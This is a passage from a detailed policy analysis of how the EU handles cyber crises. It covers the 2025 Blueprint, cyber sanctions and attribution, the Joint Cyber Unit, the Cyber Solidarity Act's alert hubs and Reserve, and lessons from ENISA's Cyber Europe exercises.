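Governments made smaller changes in the same direction. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Recommendation for an EU Blueprint* (2025) listed help with handling incidents among ENISA's tasks, and the Council added "upon request". The Commission also wanted a joint exercise with NATO to cover cases that might trigger Articles 4 or 5 of the NATO treaty, on consultation and collective defence. The Council kept the exercise but dropped the reference to the articles. One draft had EU-CyCLONe preparing strategic political messages for the Council. By 24 April, the presidency's third compromise on the Commission's text had reduced this to a simple briefing.

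Unlike the others, the first change in the table made the Blueprint more useful. The Commission's main response instructions applied to a cyber crisis "established under the IPCR". In the ports case, they would have started only when Ireland activated the IPCR. No presidency has ever done so for a cyber incident, so the instructions might never have applied. The Council wrote a longer chapter that applies as soon as an incident is large-scale. The drawback is that no one formally declares a cyber crisis, so governments can disagree about whether they are in one.

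The Council also added practical tasks that the Commission had left out, including contact points with Europol, a list of lessons from past incidents and detailed diagrams of who informs whom.

### The follow-up tasks

The diagrams were due by 20 June 2026, a year after the Blueprint's publication, but have not been published. EU-CyCLONe may have an internal version, but a port authority or transport ministry can't base its plans on diagrams it hasn't seen.

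The Commission has until the end of 2026 to propose secure communication tools. Its original plan called for agreement on the tools by then, but the Council allowed another year. The Council also dropped several features the Commission had listed, including end-to-end encryption and post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The Commission can still include them in its proposal.

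The Commission must review the Blueprint with governments at least every four years, so the first review is due by June 2029. It may be worth doing sooner, because the review should consider any revision of the EU law on ENISA's mandate. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity* (2026) would replace that law.

### Whether a non-binding text is enough

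The Blueprint is not legally binding. It relies on governments' goodwill, so it could fail in a crisis, when they are most likely to ignore it. For example, Belgium might hold back the software firm's customer list to protect the firm, or Poland might play down its queues before an election.

The usual reply is that the Blueprint only has to coordinate. Many failures in a crisis happen because officials don't know whom to call, or because two offices write the same report while a third waits for it, not because anyone refuses to cooperate. Agreed procedures can fix this without penalties, because everyone gains from following them. ENISA welcomed the Blueprint partly because it clarifies how the different bodies interact. *Europe's Cyber Blueprint Is a Model for Regional Cybersecurity Cooperation* (2025), from the US think tank ITIF, praises the Blueprint's unified response framework. Both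 judgements came before the first exercise to test the Blueprint, so they are about its design.

Member states are also more politically committed to the 2025 Blueprint than they were to the 2017 version. They never formally adopted the earlier text, as the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* points out. They negotiated and adopted the 2025 Blueprint themselves, which makes it more awkward for them to ignore.

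The reply is convincing for exchanging file fingerprints or arranging a call, but less so where interests conflict, for instance when three countries want the same specialists. A binding text might not do much better there. Under the IPCR decision, which is binding, governments need only "endeavour" to contribute information, and the treaty exception for essential security interests would still apply under any new regulation.

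Binding rules could help more with timing. They could require EU-CyCLONe to brief the Council within 12 hours of activating, even if only to report what it doesn't know. This would not force any government to reveal secrets, and ministers would be briefed even if the assessment was slow.

To coordinate, though, the Blueprint has to specify who sends what to whom. CERT-EU's assessment, *EU Cyber Crisis Management 2.0*, describes it as a "scene-setter" that officials still have to put into practice with more detailed guidance. The diagrams were supposed to supply much of that detail. If they are still missing, their absence is probably a bigger weakness than the Blueprint's lack of legal force, and governments could add them without passing a law.

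## Naming and sanctioning the attacker

Ministers who want to respond to the attacker behind a cyberattack on a port must know, or at least have good reason to suspect, who it is, although engineers can restore the port's computers and officials can divert its ships without knowing. The ministers' main means of responding together is the Cyber Diplomacy Toolbox, a set of joint foreign-policy measures. The Council of the EU's *Sanctions against cyber-attacks* page dates it to June 2017. A 2023 revision allowed for longer-term strategies against repeat attackers.

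### From a private message to a sanction

The mildest measure is for diplomats to privately ask another government to stop an attack or to act against criminals on its territory. This allows the other government to back down without embarrassment, but outsiders rarely learn whether it did.

A government can also protest publicly. In July 2026 France planned to summon the Russian ambassador over a cyber campaign against ten European countries, according to European Pravda's *EU exposes multi-year Russian cyber campaign* (2026).

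The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, can issue a declaration for all 27 governments. These declarations vary a good deal in strength. In 2021 the EU merely urged China to act against malicious activity coming from its territory. In 2025 Czechia blamed an attack on its foreign ministry on a group associated with China's Ministry of State Security, and the EU declared its solidarity, in a statement that Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Cyber* (2025) reproduces. The declaration of July 2026, the EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, went further. In it the EU itself named a culprit, the 16th Centre of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB). (The EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

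Sanctions are the most severe of these measures and the only ones with a detailed legal procedure. Governments don't have to try the milder ones first. In July 2026, for example, the EU issued its declaration and new sanctions on the same day.

### Getting onto the sanctions list

The EU has had a sanctions regime for cyberattacks since May 2019. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2019) covers attacks with a "significant effect", and attempted attacks that could have had one, if they are an external threat to the EU or its member states. An attack counts as external if, for example, it comes from outside the EU, uses servers there or has the support of someone there. The police, rather than the sanctions regime, would deal with a gang that works from Lisbon, uses only Portuguese servers and has no foreign help.

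Seven factors can make an effect significant:

- the scale and severity of the disruption
- the number of people and organisations affected
- the number of member states concerned
- the economic loss
- the attacker's gain
- the amount or nature of the stolen data
- the nature of any commercially sensitive data that the attacker saw

The decision contains no thresholds, and governments can rely on any of these factors. The test is therefore broader than the definition of a large-scale incident and could cover silent espionage against a single foreign ministry. The Council can also use the regime after attacks on countries outside the EU or on international organisations.

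A member state or the High Representative proposes a name, and the Council must agree unanimously, so any government can block a listing. The Council has to give the person its reasons and review the decision if they submit comments. Since listed people can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, governments need reasons they can defend in public, which may be difficult if the best evidence comes from a spy.

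Member states must refuse a listed person entry, with some exceptions, and freeze any assets the person has in the EU. Nobody in the EU may make money available to the person, even indirectly. This ban may have the most immediate effect in a ransomware case. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) lists Vitaly Kovalev, whom it describes as a senior figure in the Trickbot and Conti malware programs. If Kovalev were behind the ports attack, the Belgian software firm could break the law by paying the ransom.

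Listings lapse unless the Council renews them. The current ones run until 18 May 2027, and the legal framework until 18 May 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027*.

### Three kinds of attribution

Attribution means identifying who is behind an attack, but people use the word for three different judgements.

Technical attribution connects an attack to particular tools, servers and people. The Council of the EU gave its reasons for the first listings in the amended *Council Decision (CFSP) 2019/797* (2019). It linked Zhang Shilong to the hacker group APT10 through malware that Zhang had developed and tested, and Gao Qiang through the servers from which the group controlled its attacks.

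Legal attribution is a judgement that a state is responsible for an attack under international law. The hacker's nationality is not enough to establish this. An intelligence officer on duty acts for the state, but a private hacker usually does so only if the state gave the hacker instructions or directed or controlled the attack. In its declaration of July 2026, the EU used almost the same words about some of the criminals, activists and companies linked to Russia, without specifying which ones.

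Political attribution is a government's decision to name the attacker publicly. A government may be certain who was responsible and still keep quiet, perhaps to protect a source or a trade negotiation.

Each member state decides for itself whether to attribute a cyberattack to a foreign state. The preamble to the 2019 decision calls this "a sovereign political decision", and the EU can only help governments coordinate. The preamble also separates sanctions from attribution, so the EU can sanction a Russian officer without formally holding Russia responsible. The EU can also name an attacker without sanctioning it. OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* notes that the Council did not add the FSB's 16th Centre to the sanctions list on the day the EU exposed it.

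That declaration is probably the closest the EU has come to making an attribution of its own. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* describes it as made on behalf of all 27 member states. But each government had to agree to it, and France also published a separate national attribution.

### Who is on the list, and how long it took

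The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records six rounds of listings up to July 2026, and a seventh followed in November.

| Date | Added | Example of an attack | Time from attack to listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | 6 people, 3 organisations | Attempt to enter the Wi-Fi network of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, in April 2018 | 2 years 3 months |
| October 2020 | 2 people, 1 organisation | Attack on the German parliament in 2015 | About 5 years |
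| June 2024 | 6 people | Ransomware campaigns by the group Wizard Spider | No single date |
| January 2025 | 3 people | Attacks on Estonia in 2020 | Over 4 years |
| March 2026 | 2 people, 3 organisations | Break-ins to over 65,000 devices in six member states in 2022–2023 | Over 2 years |
| July 2026 | 8 people, 4 organisations | Attack on a Danish water utility in December 2024 | 1 year 7 months |
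| November 2026 | 1 organisation | Junk-traffic attacks by NoName057(16), active since March 2022 | Up to 4 years 8 months |

The dates for the March 2026 case come from Cybersecurity Help's *EU imposes new sanctions on Chinese and Iranian firms over cyberattacks*, a secondary source. Martin (2026) reports the November listing in *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*.

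In July 2026 the list contained 27 people and 11 organisations, so it should now contain 27 people and 12 organisations, unless the Council has since removed any. Almost half of these listings date from 2026. The Council added nobody between October 2020 and June 2024, even though the EU publicly blamed Russia for the Viasat attack during that time.

The cyber sanctions list doesn't include everyone the EU has sanctioned for hacking. Since October 2024 the Council has had a separate regime for Russia's destabilising activities. In December 2025 it used that regime to sanction members of unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service (Ukrainska Pravda, *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats*, 2025). Other officers of the same unit are on the cyber list. The separate regime probably also explains why the EU announced sanctions on nine people in July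 2026 while the cyber regulation contains only eight.

The long delays in 2020 are partly excusable because the regime didn't exist until 2019. The later ones could reflect slow investigations, a shortage of publishable evidence or the search for unanimity, and public sources don't show how much each contributed. But even the shortest delay in the table is 19 months. In the ports case, the crisis roundtable meets on the fourth day. Ministers there could use private contacts or a declaration, but new sanctions would almost certainly come long after the ports had reopened.

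### A year without a joint attribution

EuRepoC, the Heidelberg-led research project, calls an attribution joint only if several countries publish a shared assessment, not if they reach the same conclusion in separate statements. By this definition, Bendiek and colleagues found no joint attribution in 2025 for any specific incident targeting an EU country. They found five for incidents elsewhere. EU countries took part in two of those, alongside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), so EU governments are evidently able to attribute attacks jointly.

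Their explanation is that official attribution is a national prerogative, which makes the result "not surprising, but still concerning". They also suspect that governments lack a structured process and don't pool their data. On 9 December 2025, at least nine EU countries joined the US and others in an advisory linking two pro-Russian hacker groups, NoName057(16) and CARR, to the Russian state. Denmark didn't join, but nine days later it acted on its own and attributed several attacks on Danish organisations to the same groups.

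The Danish case is suggestive, but Denmark may have just wanted to speak for its own victims. The finding of zero joint attributions is more reliable than EuRepoC's counts of attacks, because a joint attribution is public by definition and hard for researchers to miss. But it is less damning than it sounds, because many incidents don't call for joint attribution. Ransomware gangs, for instance, often identify themselves to extort their victims.

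EU-level declarations were also rare in 2025. Apart from the statement on Czechia, EuRepoC's researchers found only one, the EEAS's *Hybrid threats / Russia* of July 2025, which endorsed earlier attributions by Germany, Czechia and France. They read it as a sign of "more fragmentation than cooperation". That seems a little harsh, since endorsing an attribution is a form of coordination when the decision to attribute is national. The July 2026 declaration came after their study. It covers a series of attacks over several years and might not meet EuRepoC's definition, but it shows that 27 governments can agree on who was responsible.

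### Whether naming attackers deters them

The EU justifies these measures mainly as deterrence. According to the preamble to the 2019 decision, signalling a joint response "influences the behaviour of potential aggressors". The EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) claims that the July 2026 package, the EU's largest so far, significantly raises Russia's costs. The argument needs four premises:

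1. Defenders can identify the attacker.
2. Governments will name the attacker reasonably soon.
3. Being named or sanctioned costs the attacker something.
4. The cost is high enough to change what the attacker does next.

Investigators often identify an attacker eventually, but the attribution can remain uncertain for months. A EuRepoC study linked the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system to Sandworm, a GRU group. Five months after the study appeared, the EU blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for sabotaging Polish heating and power plants. If these were the same attack, as seems likely, the two accounts agreed on the country but not on the agency. That may be enough for a protest to Moscow, but it isn't enough to sanction individual officers.

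The sanctions record counts against the second premise. Someone planning an attack today could reasonably expect to face no sanctions for years, and might have changed jobs by then. Governments can issue declarations faster, but they have made few of them.

The effect of a listing depends on the target. A GRU officer with no European bank account and no plans to travel to the EU loses very little. Businesses are more exposed. ML.Cloud, a company listed in July 2026, provides the technical infrastructure for a hosting service that ransomware gangs use. The Council gives it an address in Riga, where an EU asset freeze applies.

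The evidence is worst for the last premise. The Council put the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies on its first list in 2020, but according to the regulation of July 2026, the centre "remains active" in attacking the EU or its members. Tougher action has not worked much better. In July 2025, police in eleven European countries and the United States raided NoName057(16)'s network and arrested two people. According to Bendiek and colleagues, the group resurfaced six days after the operation ended, became more active and focused more on critical infrastructure.

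Sanctions may still have had some effect, because the same attackers might have done more without them, and nobody can count the attacks they decided against. Only four of the 34 operations attributed to China in 2025 targeted EU countries, and EuRepoC's researchers think China may be showing restraint. But they also think they are missing many Chinese operations, and there is no evidence that any restraint comes from fear of EU sanctions. Deterrence is therefore at best unproven, and Russia's military hackers show little sign of being deterred.

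A more modest defence of public attribution is that it sets norms and unites allies, even if the attacker ignores it. If governments say nothing when someone sabotages a power plant, such attacks may come to seem normal. The July 2026 declaration therefore invokes the UN framework of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace.

There is better evidence that it unites allies. The EU and Britain adopted cyber sanctions in parallel for the first time in July 2026, and NATO's governing council followed their statements by calling on Russia to stop, according to The Kyiv Independent. Two months earlier, eight countries outside the EU said they would follow its renewed cyber sanctions, as The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reported. Wider participation also leaves a sanctioned person with fewer places to travel or keep money.

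But norms need consistency, which has been lacking. EuRepoC's researchers found no joint European response specifically to the attacks on the Norwegian dam and a Danish waterworks, so Norway and Denmark reacted alone. The Council did not sanction Z-Pentest, the group it blames for the Danish attack, until July 2026. The two aims also conflict somewhat, because deterrence benefits from a quick response, even by one government, while a norm gains more from a statement that dozens of governments support, which takes longer to arrange.

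### When there is nobody to name

The Toolbox is of no use when an incident has no attacker. The sanctions regime covers only actions that the system's owner hasn't authorised or that the law forbids, and its preamble directs sanctions at attacks that someone "wilfully carried out". A faulty software update is neither an intrusion nor intentional. After the CrowdStrike outage, the EU had no hacker whose assets it could freeze and no hostile government to protest to. The threat of sanctions also can't deter mistakes. Customers may still have claims against the supplier, but those are for courts and regulators.

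In the first hours of an incident, officials may not know what caused it. The CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe can start work anyway, because a hospital needs its computers back whatever the cause. Ministers have more reason to wait before naming an attacker. If they blamed a foreign state and the cause turned out to be a faulty software update, they would have to withdraw the accusation, and other governments would be slower to believe the next one.

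## Shared responders: the Joint Cyber Unit and the Cyber Solidarity Act

Within days of a cyberattack on a port, a small country can run out of people who know how to rebuild the servers. EU governments could help one another by pooling information about attacks, people who can respond to them, or authority over those people, and each requires a government to give up more than the last. Poland can send Portugal a file fingerprint and keep a copy, but lending Portugal two analysts leaves it with two fewer at home. If an EU office could order those analysts to Lisbon, Poland might lose them during its own emergency.

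The CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe mostly share information. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a Joint Cyber Unit to pool responders as well, but the plan stalled. The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 got further by paying private firms to respond to incidents.

### A room in Brussels and teams to send

In June 2021 the European Commission complained that the EU had no common platform where its cyber communities (civilian cybersecurity authorities, police, diplomats and, where appropriate, the armed forces) could exchange information safely and mobilise responders. Its *Commission Recommendation of 23.6.2021 on building a Joint Cyber Unit* (2021) proposed a physical and virtual platform. The physical part would be a shared space linked to the office that ENISA was setting up in Brussels to work with CERT-EU. The virtual part would be secure tools for working together remotely.

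ENISA, Europol, CERT-EU, the Commission, the EU's diplomatic service and both cyber networks would have taken part in the unit under memoranda of understanding, keeping their existing powers and without creating a new EU body. The plan centred on rapid reaction teams of experts and equipment that participants would identify in advance and could send to a country in trouble.

The Commission wanted to build the unit in four steps over two years:

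1. Participants list the responders and equipment available in the EU and start to assess who should do what.
2. They write an EU incident and crisis response plan, begin joint preparations and finish the assessment. The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief then ask the Council to endorse a report based on it.
3. The unit opens and can send out rapid reaction teams.
4. Private companies join, and the participants report on progress. According to Pingen, writing for the legal journal eucrim, this step was due by 30 June 2023.

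The Council responded on 19 October 2021 with conclusions, which are a political statement without legal force. Their title referred only to "exploring the potential" of the initiative, so Digital Policy Alert's *EU Joint Cyber Unit* overstates them when it describes them as a call for the unit's creation. There is no public sign that the Council ever gave the endorsement needed for the third step, or that the unit sent a team anywhere.

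No official explanation for this appears to be public, but at the plan's launch Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, warned that the Council could split over national sovereignty (Mangin, *European Commission proposes new Joint Cyber Unit for more cooperation*).

The plan left national powers alone, so the objection may have had more to do with how the unit would work in practice. A country that had put its best analysts on a shared list would have found it awkward to refuse a request for them. The Commission also wanted participants to exchange information on a "need to share" basis instead of "need to know", which is a lot to ask of intelligence services. EU-CyCLONe, which governments had designed themselves, was only nine months old, and some governments may have seen little reason to add a second forum for operational cooperation, especially one that a Commission working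 group would prepare.

Much of the plan survived in other forms. The table pairs the plan's main parts with their closest equivalents today. Two of those parts appear in the EEAS's *Commission proposes a Joint Cyber Unit to step up response*.

| Part of the planned unit | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU incident and crisis response plan | The Blueprint of 2025 |
| Rapid reaction teams | Private responders in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
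| Protocols for mutual assistance | EU grants for a country that sends technical help to another |
| National and cross-border monitoring centres | National and cross-border cyber hubs |
| Cooperation with private companies | ENISA's cyber partnership programme |
| A shared space for engineers, police, diplomats and the military | No obvious equivalent |

### The alert system

Three of these equivalents come from the Cyber Solidarity Act. Its European Cybersecurity Alert System is a network of monitoring centres called cyber hubs. Hub analysts combine information from many organisations, including logs and sensor data, to try to spot attacks earlier than a CSIRT, which does much of its work on incidents that somebody has already reported.

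Suppose that, a week before the ports attack, a server at the Belgian software firm and another at a Dutch logistics company had contacted the same unfamiliar address at night. Either connection alone would have been easy to dismiss. An analyst who saw both might have warned the two companies in time.

Participation in the Cyber Solidarity Act's network of hubs is voluntary. A government that wants to join designates a national hub, which can be its CSIRT. Countries can then connect their national hubs in a cross-border hub, under a written agreement on what they will share. Cross-border hubs must alert the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe to signs of a large-scale incident.

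The EU uses funding to encourage governments to share. It pays up to half the cost of buying and running a national hub's equipment. For a cross-border hub, it pays up to 75% of the purchase cost and up to half the running costs. A country that takes money for a national hub but hasn't joined a cross-border hub within two years gets no further support until it does.

The results have been poor so far. Muncaster reports that procurement delays had kept two cross-border hubs, ENSOC and ATHENA, from operating by the time the EU's Court of Auditors published its findings in September 2026. The auditors also found that the system still lacked the necessary cooperation agreements, a common classification system and technical standards. Euronews' *The EU spent billions on a cyberattack shield* (2026) described the warning system as still not fully switched on after about 20 months.

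The missing agreements and standards may be the more serious problem, because a late delivery of servers holds up one hub, but without a common format even working hubs can't easily compare what they see. The Act required ENISA to issue guidelines on formats by 5 February 2026, and ENISA lists their validation among its work for 2025. The auditors may have done their checks before the guidelines came out. Or the guidelines may exist, but the hubs may not yet have written them into the agreements that the Act leaves them to make with one another.

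The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (ECCC), an EU body that funds cybersecurity projects, buys the hubs' equipment jointly with governments. Its governing board acknowledged in June 2026 that the centre had not completed all its tasks for 2025, but saw "no critical issues to be reported" (ECCC (2026)). That assessment seems rather lenient if the delayed hubs were among those tasks. ECCC's *2026 Call for expression of interest on Cross-border Cyber Hubs* invites governments to enlarge existing hubs or set up new ones. Starting early makes sense because buying equipment takes so long, although each new hub will also need to be connected to the others.

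### How a country gets help from the Reserve

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve is a group of private incident-response firms that the EU contracts in advance. Only certain authorities may request help through the Reserve, so a port or hospital can't do so directly.

| Who may ask | For whom | Who assesses the request | Time limit for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member state's CSIRT or cyber crisis authority | Organisations in the critical sectors that NIS2 lists | ENISA | 48 hours |
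| CERT-EU | EU institutions and agencies | ENISA | 48 hours |
| Authorities of certain countries outside the EU | Organisations in equivalent sectors | The Commission | No fixed limit, but without undue delay |

A national authority sends its request for help through the country's single point of contact. It must first take all appropriate measures of its own, then describe those measures, the victim, the likely impact and the help it wants. The government must also tell the CSIRTs Network about the request, which may discourage a government that doesn't want its neighbours to know it is struggling.

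An incident only has to be significant to qualify for the Reserve's help, so the Reserve can also respond to some of the smaller attacks whose combined effect worries Bendiek and colleagues.

If several requests arrive together, ENISA and the Commission rank them. They consider the scale and severity of the incident, the kind of organisation affected (with higher priority for essential entities under NIS2), the impact on the countries concerned, the risk of spread and the efforts the requester has already made. The Act doesn't weight these factors, and order of arrival isn't among them. If two requests rank equally, a member state's request takes priority over one from an EU institution or a country outside the EU.

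In the ports case, Portugal has asked for outside help by hour 60. If it sends its request to the Reserve at that point, ENISA's reply is due by hour 108, which is 12 hours after the ministers' representatives meet at the crisis roundtable. ENISA would presumably answer much sooner in a real emergency.

Suppose Belgium asks for help for the software firm at hour 70. Portugal asked first, and its own responders are all busy. But restoring the firm's servers could restart terminals in three countries, so ENISA and the Commission might reasonably put Belgium first. Portugal could object at the roundtable but would have no formal way to overrule them. Under the Act, once the IPCR is active in a large-scale incident, the Reserve's support follows IPCR procedures.

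The 48-hour limit applies to the reply, and the Act's articles set no deadline for responders to arrive. Firms must only show they can provide the service "within a short timeframe". A 24-hour target would suit ransomware attacks better, since a terminal may have only a few hours of stored plans.

The responders work under an agreement between their firm and the authority that requested them, and the victim may also sign. The agreement must set out who is liable for damage. Under the Act, the Commission, ENISA and the requesting authority bear no contractual liability for damage to third parties. If a responder wiped the wrong server and a shipping line lost its bookings, the shipping line would probably have to seek compensation from the firm or the port.

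### Paying for responders who may not be needed

The EU can pay firms to keep some responders available. This would waste money in a year with few incidents, so the Act allows unused services to be converted into preparedness work, such as training or exercises. Firms have to state their conversion terms when they bid. The EU can also carry unspent Reserve money over to the following year.

A country needs to time the conversion carefully. If it uses its remaining hours for training in October, it may have none left for an attack in December, but if it waits until the last week of the contract, it will have little time to organise anything useful.

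The Reserve has a small budget, which Poireault (2026), in *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks*, puts at €36 million under the EU's digital work programme for 2025–2027. That is about €1.3 million per member state over three years, before counting EU institutions and non-EU countries. An estimate attached to the European Parliament's April 2024 resolution on the Act put the funding the Reserve would draw from at about €44.5 million.

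ENISA has managed the Reserve since signing an agreement with the Commission in 2025. The Reserve became fully operational at the start of 2026, when it took over from an older programme, ENISA's Cybersecurity Support Action. Together the two programmes delivered these services in 2025:

| Service | Number |
|---|---|
| Penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses | 75 |
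| Exercises | 23 |
| Incident response retainers, which keep a firm on call | 16 |
| Studies of the threats an organisation faces | 13 |
| Risk monitoring | 2 |
| Other customised services | 16 |

Firms helped with only four incidents that year, three under the older programme and one under the Reserve. The Reserve's case may have been in Moldova, since ENISA also mentions "cyber reserve deployment activities" with that country in 2025. About nine in ten of the services were preparedness work. This isn't necessarily a bad use of the money, because a penetration test can prevent an incident, but it makes the programmes look more like subsidised security consulting than an emergency response service.

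No figures for real deployments in 2026 are public yet. ENISA tested the Reserve in the Cyber Europe exercise that June, according to Digital Watch. Each country that gets help must report on the results within two months, but the reports go to the Commission, ENISA and the two networks. The Commission's evaluation of the Act, due by 5 February 2027, may provide more information. It must cover how long replies and deployments take on average, which would show whether the Reserve is fast enough.

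### Moldova and Ukraine

Countries outside the EU can use the Reserve if their agreement to take part in the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the Reserve, covers it. At least once a year, the Commission checks whether each country has prepared properly for incidents and whether helping it fits EU foreign policy. The Council must then authorise the support, for up to a year at a time, and can withdraw the authorisation early.

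The Council made Ukraine eligible for support from the Reserve on 16 June 2026, when Moldova was already eligible. Ukraine's access will end by June 2027 unless the Council renews it. Ukraine recorded more than 5,900 cyberattacks in 2025, or about 16 a day, according to EUISS. Firms under the Reserve and its predecessor helped with four incidents in total that year. The Reserve might make a real difference to Ukraine in one bad week, but it can't do much about the daily volume of attacks. If requests from Ukraine and a member state ranked equally, the member state would also take priority.

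### Reviews that need permission

Under the Act's third mechanism, the Commission or EU-CyCLONe can ask ENISA to review a significant or large-scale incident after it has happened. With the CSIRTs Network's support, ENISA examines the main causes, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the lessons for others. It may publish a version of its report. It must leave out details of any exploited flaw that still has no fix, and must anonymise the report if an affected country asks.

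ENISA needs the approval of "the Member States concerned" before it can start a review. In the hospital laboratory case, Croatia could presumably refuse because the review would reveal poor security in its two hospitals. The Act doesn't specify whether ENISA could then continue with the other three countries. It also gives ENISA no power to demand documents from the software supplier, which probably knows more about the cause than any government.

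One practical argument for requiring consent is that ENISA depends on national authorities for much of its evidence, so a review against a government's wishes might contain little beyond press reports. But the countries with the most embarrassing failures have the strongest reason to refuse, and their failures may hold the most useful lessons. ENISA could reduce this problem a little by publishing the number of reviews that the Commission and EU-CyCLONe request and the number that governments block.

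There is no public sign of a completed review as of early December 2026. ENISA consulted governments and the Commission on the procedure at a workshop in November 2025, and its annual report, published in June 2026, still describes the procedure as a draft.

### Why hiring was easier than sharing

The Reserve gives ENISA and the Commission authority over responders, since they can refuse a request or put one country's emergency ahead of another's. On paper, that is more authority than the Joint Cyber Unit would have had. Governments could accept it because the responders don't work for them. If ENISA sends a private team to Belgium instead of Portugal, Portugal doesn't lose any of its own staff.

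The Reserve also leaves the requesting country in control. That country's own authority makes the request and signs the agreement with the firm, and no foreign police officer or intelligence analyst has to be present. The Act restates that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments can choose not to use the Reserve.

It also helped that governments had tried something similar first. In its proposal for the Act, the European Commission described the new measures as building on earlier actions that it had prepared closely with member states. Governments had learned from ENISA's older programme that they could use EU-funded experts without handing over control of an incident. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 probably mattered as well, because it made a large attack on Europe easier to imagine. These causes are hard to separate, and the Joint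 Cyber Unit might have been better received if the Commission had proposed it a year later.

### What the Reserve can't guarantee

Hiring responders makes countries depend on private firms. A responder sent to a hospital, for example, learns where its weaknesses are and may see patients' records. The responder's employer may also want to sell the hospital new software afterwards. The Act addresses part of the problem by requiring firms to show that they have no conflicts of interest and can protect confidential information. A country can also require security clearance.

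Poireault reports that all 47 firms in the Reserve have passed a check that people or organisations in the EU ultimately control them. The Act allows exceptions for EU-based firms under foreign control if there would otherwise be too few responders, but ENISA found that EU-controlled firms were capable of providing the services. These checks matter all the more because the auditors found that, at the time of their inspection, nobody was vetting recipients of EU cybersecurity funding. However, an ownership check is little guide to whose software a firm's analysts use.

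Using government responders instead of private firms is mostly a theoretical option. Governments would need to employ more responders than they normally use, and many people with the right skills already work for security companies. Even ENISA has trouble keeping staff for this work, because most of the team that runs these services is on temporary contracts tied to the Commission's funding. ENISA warns that the turnover takes up a lot of time.

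The objection about scale is stronger. Four incidents is very few compared with the thousands that ENISA analysed from 2025, though about half of those were low-impact floods of junk traffic. A single large attack is a better test. In the laboratory case, a Reserve firm could rebuild servers and look for the intruders, but it might have nobody who knows the supplier's program. If ten countries asked for help on the same day, the same 47 firms would also be getting calls from their private customers, and advance contracts reserve only the hours that the EU has bought.

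Duplication is a weaker objection to the Reserve than to the hubs. Spare responders are useful in a large attack if someone tracks where they are, even though the EU already had other ways to send them, including a defence project coordinated by Lithuania with its own cyber rapid response teams. Overlapping monitoring centres are harder to justify, because they ask the same few analysts in each country for the same data. A government can avoid some of this by making its CSIRT the national hub. It would then need to be sure that the hub adds more than a new name and an EU grant, such as access to its neighbours' sensor data.

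## What the exercises test and what they have shown

No Council presidency has activated the IPCR for a cyber incident, so much of the public evidence on whether the system works comes from exercises. ENISA organises two main series. In Cyber Europe, thousands of engineers and crisis managers handle a simulated attack. In BlueOLEx, senior officials from the national cyber authorities rehearse the decisions such an attack would require.

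### Two kinds of rehearsal

ENISA has held Cyber Europe roughly every two years since 2010. Each recent edition lasted two days and concentrated on a few sectors. Participants mostly join online and do the jobs they would have in a real incident. At a power company, for example, an engineer examines a suspicious file while a colleague reports the incident to the national CSIRT. The organisers advance the scenario with injects, which are scripted events such as a new failure or a question from a simulated journalist. The 2024 edition had around 28,000 injects, or between five and six per participant, according to ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024). Participants respond through their usual channels, so an outdated phone number causes the same trouble as in a real attack.

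BlueOLEx is much smaller and consists mainly of discussion. The name stands for Blueprint Operational Level Exercise (European Commission, *Commission and EU countries simulate large-scale cyber-attacks to improve preparedness*, 2024). The exercise has taken place every year since 2019. EU-CyCLONe's officers have held their own exercise, CySOPex, every year since 2021.

| Exercise | Date | Scenario | Participants | Published lesson |
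|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Europe 2024 | 19–20 June 2024 | Attacks on energy companies during a dispute with a fictitious country | About 5,000 | Authorities need to check for effects in other countries |
| BlueOLEx 2024, Rome | 8 November 2024 | Built on the Cyber Europe 2024 scenario | Heads of national cyber authorities, the Commission, ENISA and a CSIRTs Network representative | None in detail |
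| Cyber Europe 2026 | 10–11 June 2026 | Attacks on railways, ports and ships | Over 5,000 by ENISA's count | None yet |

BlueOLEx was also due in 2025 and 2026, but no lessons from either edition appear to be public.

### What went wrong in 2024

The best public record is the after-action report on Cyber Europe 2024, which ENISA based on surveys, interviews and observers' notes. In the exercise, energy companies reported incidents effectively to their national authorities and CSIRTs, but the observers found no evidence that the companies exchanged information with their counterparts in other countries.

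The authorities had a similar problem in a simulated incident involving gas storage in two countries. The 2016 NIS Directive required a country to inform any other country significantly affected by an incident, but this happened only if the CSIRT or authority that received the report considered effects abroad. There was no clear evidence that officials asked companies about such effects. Some CSIRTs named other affected countries, but the observers couldn't tell how the CSIRTs had identified them.

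Cybersecurity authorities also struggled to judge what the attacks meant for energy supplies. A separate EU law gives cross-border electricity incidents a clear procedure that involves the authorities in EU-CyCLONe, but there was no procedure for activating emergency measures across borders for gas.

These findings are specific enough to act on, but the report's action list mostly leaves them out. Its eight lessons each have an owner and a deadline, but all concern how to run the next exercise, for example by giving players more feedback. No one is assigned to write the missing gas procedure. ENISA explains that it can usually only offer guidance, because the company, sector or country concerned is responsible for acting on such findings.

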